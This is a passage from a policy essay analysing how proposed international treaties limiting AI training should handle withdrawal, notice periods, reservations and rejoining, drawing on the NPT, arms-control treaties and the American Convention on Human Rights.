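Now suppose that A uses the notice period to prepare in secret. It recruits staff, designs a training run and gathers data, and so saves three months of work after it leaves. Its lead grows from two months to five under the first rule, and from nothing to three months under the other two. If B saves as much time by preparing too, A's extra advantage disappears. Under the first rule, then:

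A's lead = B's delay in giving notice + time A saves by preparing − time B saves by preparing

This formula does not include the length of the notice period, so under the first rule A leads by two months whether the accord requires four months' notice or twelve. A longer period gives the members more time to bargain and inspect each other, but it also gives A more time to prepare. The length matters more directly under the third rule, because B must decide before A leaves.

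A head start of a few months could matter. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an accord froze that gap and China then gained five months by leaving first, the American lead would shrink to two months. If the United States left first with the same gain, its lead would grow to a year. In practice, a limit on training might narrow the gap before anyone left, because the leading country could not use its full capacity.

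The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, used the second rule. Any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed for all five powers two years later. Between 1934 and 1936, Japan's navy worked on designs for the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built. Those ships were far above the treaty's size limit, but the limit applied to building ships and did not cover design work.

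The United States also prepared before leaving the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. It gave six months' notice in February 2019, citing Russian violations, and announced in March that it would start making components for such missiles. It tested one in August, 16 days after the exit took effect. Any limit on AI training would leave a similar gap unless it also covered preparation, which is much harder to define and detect than training itself.

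The third rule seems best for an accord with several members. It removes the head start that comes from leaving first, without letting one government end the limits for everyone. B's notice could lapse automatically if A revoked its own, so that B would not have to leave when it had given notice only as a precaution. The remaining members might still see little point in an accord that both the United States and China had left.

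### Three draft treaties and their exit terms

Researchers have proposed notice periods of four, six and twelve months for treaties limiting AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require a review of that threshold at least once a year. Scher and colleagues propose the same initial ceiling. Finke recommends terms for a similar limit among China and the members of NATO but does not draft a full treaty.

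| Term | Article 78 of the American Convention | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Must something extraordinary have happened? | No | Yes, and the notice must describe it | Yes, in the leaver's own judgment | Yes |
| Extra duties for the leaver | To answer for earlier violations | None in the exit clause | To give up the means of building dangerous AI | None proposed |
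| Length of the agreement | No end date | No end date | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |

Miotti's withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's, but it requires six months' notice instead of three, and the notice goes to the UN Secretary-General rather than the Security Council. Miotti gives no reason for choosing six months. Because the clause lets the withdrawing state decide whether its supreme interests are in danger, it would probably have been no better than the NPT's at stopping North Korea from withdrawing.

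Finke bases his four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve. If the notice period were longer than the outsider's construction time, members would still be bound when the outsider caught up. Finke notes that four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so it is short but not unusual.

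The argument supports a maximum notice period only when the threat comes from outside the accord. It does not show that four months is long enough when the withdrawing member is itself the danger. That member may already have the chips and buildings it needs. With no construction to delay it, four months would give the other members little time to negotiate, inspect or prepare a response. If an outsider is catching up with all the members, it also seems better for them to raise the limit together than for each to leave.

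Scher and colleagues set a twelve-month withdrawal period mainly because they worry about what the departing state might do. During that year, the state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. These range from cyber operations to military strikes, which the draft treats as a last resort.

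These terms go much further than the duties that survive under Article 78, and Scher and colleagues say they found no close precedent for them. A state that leaves the American Convention remains answerable only for its past acts, whereas a state that left this agreement would lose the physical ability to do what the agreement prohibits, so the central restriction would in effect still apply.

Enforcing this would be difficult. A government would have much less reason to leave if it were willing to dismantle its chips, and any government leaving to build superintelligence would have every reason to refuse. A treaty also cannot remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter against the use of force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but whether that right covers an attack on a technology still under development is highly disputed.

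Some proposals would make an accord's terms self-enforcing. American and Chinese officials could install off switches in each other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. If a country withdrew, its chips would then stop working without an attack. Both governments would have to accept that a rival could shut down part of their economy, which seems a lot to ask of countries that do not trust each other.

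Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from other arms treaties. But the naval treaty let a member end it after an initial period, and Japan used that right. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a period without exits than for a permanent ban on leaving.

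He also suggests that an outsider's progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, but negotiators would almost certainly have foreseen it.

### Does easy exit attract members or invite them to leave?

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows how a right to withdraw can make a treaty easier to join. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, American negotiators needed that right to win the Senate's consent, because some senators might have wanted to resume testing if China, which was not expected to join, began to test. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

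An exit right may matter even more for AI, because governments are less sure what they would be giving up. Finke argues that a state's view of the risks and benefits will probably change faster than in other fields, so states will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. But an easy exit does not guarantee that states will ratify. The Council of Europe's AI convention has one, and no state had ratified it by late October 2026.

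Scher and colleagues argue, by contrast, that one withdrawal could start a race, so the agreement needs barriers to leaving. A government deciding whether to close a data centre will also want assurance that its rival cannot soon reopen one. Only one state has left the NPT, but this offers limited reassurance for an AI accord because nuclear weapons take years to develop and inspectors can often detect the work.

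If a treaty is too hard to leave, a state may also stay and cheat. Iran has talked for years about leaving the NPT. Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* describes a bill introduced in March 2026, and in November a senior lawmaker said that parliament was ready to legislate once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Iran was still a member then, but it had suspended inspectors' access in July 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites.

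In DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), the analyst Shahin Modarres says that staying in the treaty while limiting inspections appeals to Iran because it keeps others uncertain about its intentions. Formal notice of withdrawal would remove much of that uncertainty and give Israel and the United States three months to react.

Scher and colleagues' terms could create a stronger version of the same incentive. A state that announces its exit must surrender its chips, while a state that cheats keeps them until someone catches it. The terms therefore work only if inspectors are very likely to detect cheating. Where detection is less likely, an accord should treat an open departure less harshly than a hidden breach, because the departure warns the other members.

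An accord that limits AI development should probably let states leave but deny them a head start. The matching rule does this better than a very long notice period or a ban on leaving. An agreement to share test results or report incidents can make leaving much easier, since a member that leaves gains little over the others and wide membership is worth more.

### Which treaty devices are worth borrowing?

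The notice period for withdrawal carries over best, although its purpose changes. In the American Convention, the year's notice mainly protects people who might need the Court. In an AI accord, it would mainly give rivals time to respond, so inspections would have to continue and probably intensify during the notice period. North Korea did not offer to admit any inspectors during its notice period in 1993. An accord should also require a state that suspends or revokes its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to withdraw. Such a clause in the NPT would have ruled out North Korea's exit on one day's notice.

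A duty to give reasons is less useful on its own. The NPT required reasons, but North Korea gave weak ones and still left in practice. The British and American draft of the 1963 test ban treaty contained a stronger version. It listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another member or a test by a state outside the treaty, and would have let the departing state call a conference to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted more general wording, partly to avoid implying that the treaty was aimed at China, and the final text omitted the conference.

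AI negotiators could revive that idea and make the conference compulsory, for example within 30 days of a notice. The members could then try to fix the problem, correct a mistaken suspicion or raise the limit for everyone. A compulsory conference seems more useful than the Inter-American Court's list of suspicious circumstances, because rivals are more likely to bargain over a complaint than to agree on whether the complainant is sincere.

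AI accords need to treat reservations more strictly than the American Convention on Human Rights does. The ordinary rules apply a reservation separately between each pair of states. That can work for inspections but not for a limit on training, because a model trained under an exemption exists regardless of which other states accepted the exemption.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offers a better model. It prohibits reservations to its main articles but allows them to its technical annexes if they are compatible with its purpose. An AI accord could likewise prohibit exemptions from its central limits but allow some flexibility on reporting. But a ban on reservations is not a complete safeguard. The United States joined the chemical weapons treaty and then passed a law allowing its president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Miotti's draft has no clause on reservations,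 so the Vienna rules would leave largely open which ones countries could make.

An AI accord could easily copy the rule that a state remains liable for earlier breaches after it withdraws, but this would do less for a rival state than for a victim of torture. A court can order a state to pay a former prisoner, but no plausible payment would restore a lost lead in AI. It would be more valuable to keep a departing state bound by duties concerning what it gained as a member. For instance, it should have to keep other members' secrets that it learned through inspections and stop using any technology they had shared.

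Nuclear trade offers a precedent for a milder version of Scher and colleagues' demand for chips. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left the NPT. Countries that export advanced chips could attach a similar condition to their sales. It would not work on a country that made its own chips, but it would cover most others, and each buyer would have accepted it in advance.

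A way for states to rejoin is also worth including. The Inter-American Court treated Venezuela's absence as if it had never happened, but an AI accord could not do the same. If states could rejoin without conditions, one could leave, train a forbidden model and return with the model still in its possession. South Africa's entry into the NPT in 1991 shows how a state can join after building what a treaty prohibits. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining, and inspectors later checked its records against its stock of enriched uranium.

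A returning AI power could similarly declare which models it had trained, open its records, and place the models under supervision or delete them. This would be harder to check than in South Africa, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy of a model. The accord could therefore admit the state on probation, with closer inspections and no vote on changing the limits until the other members were satisfied.
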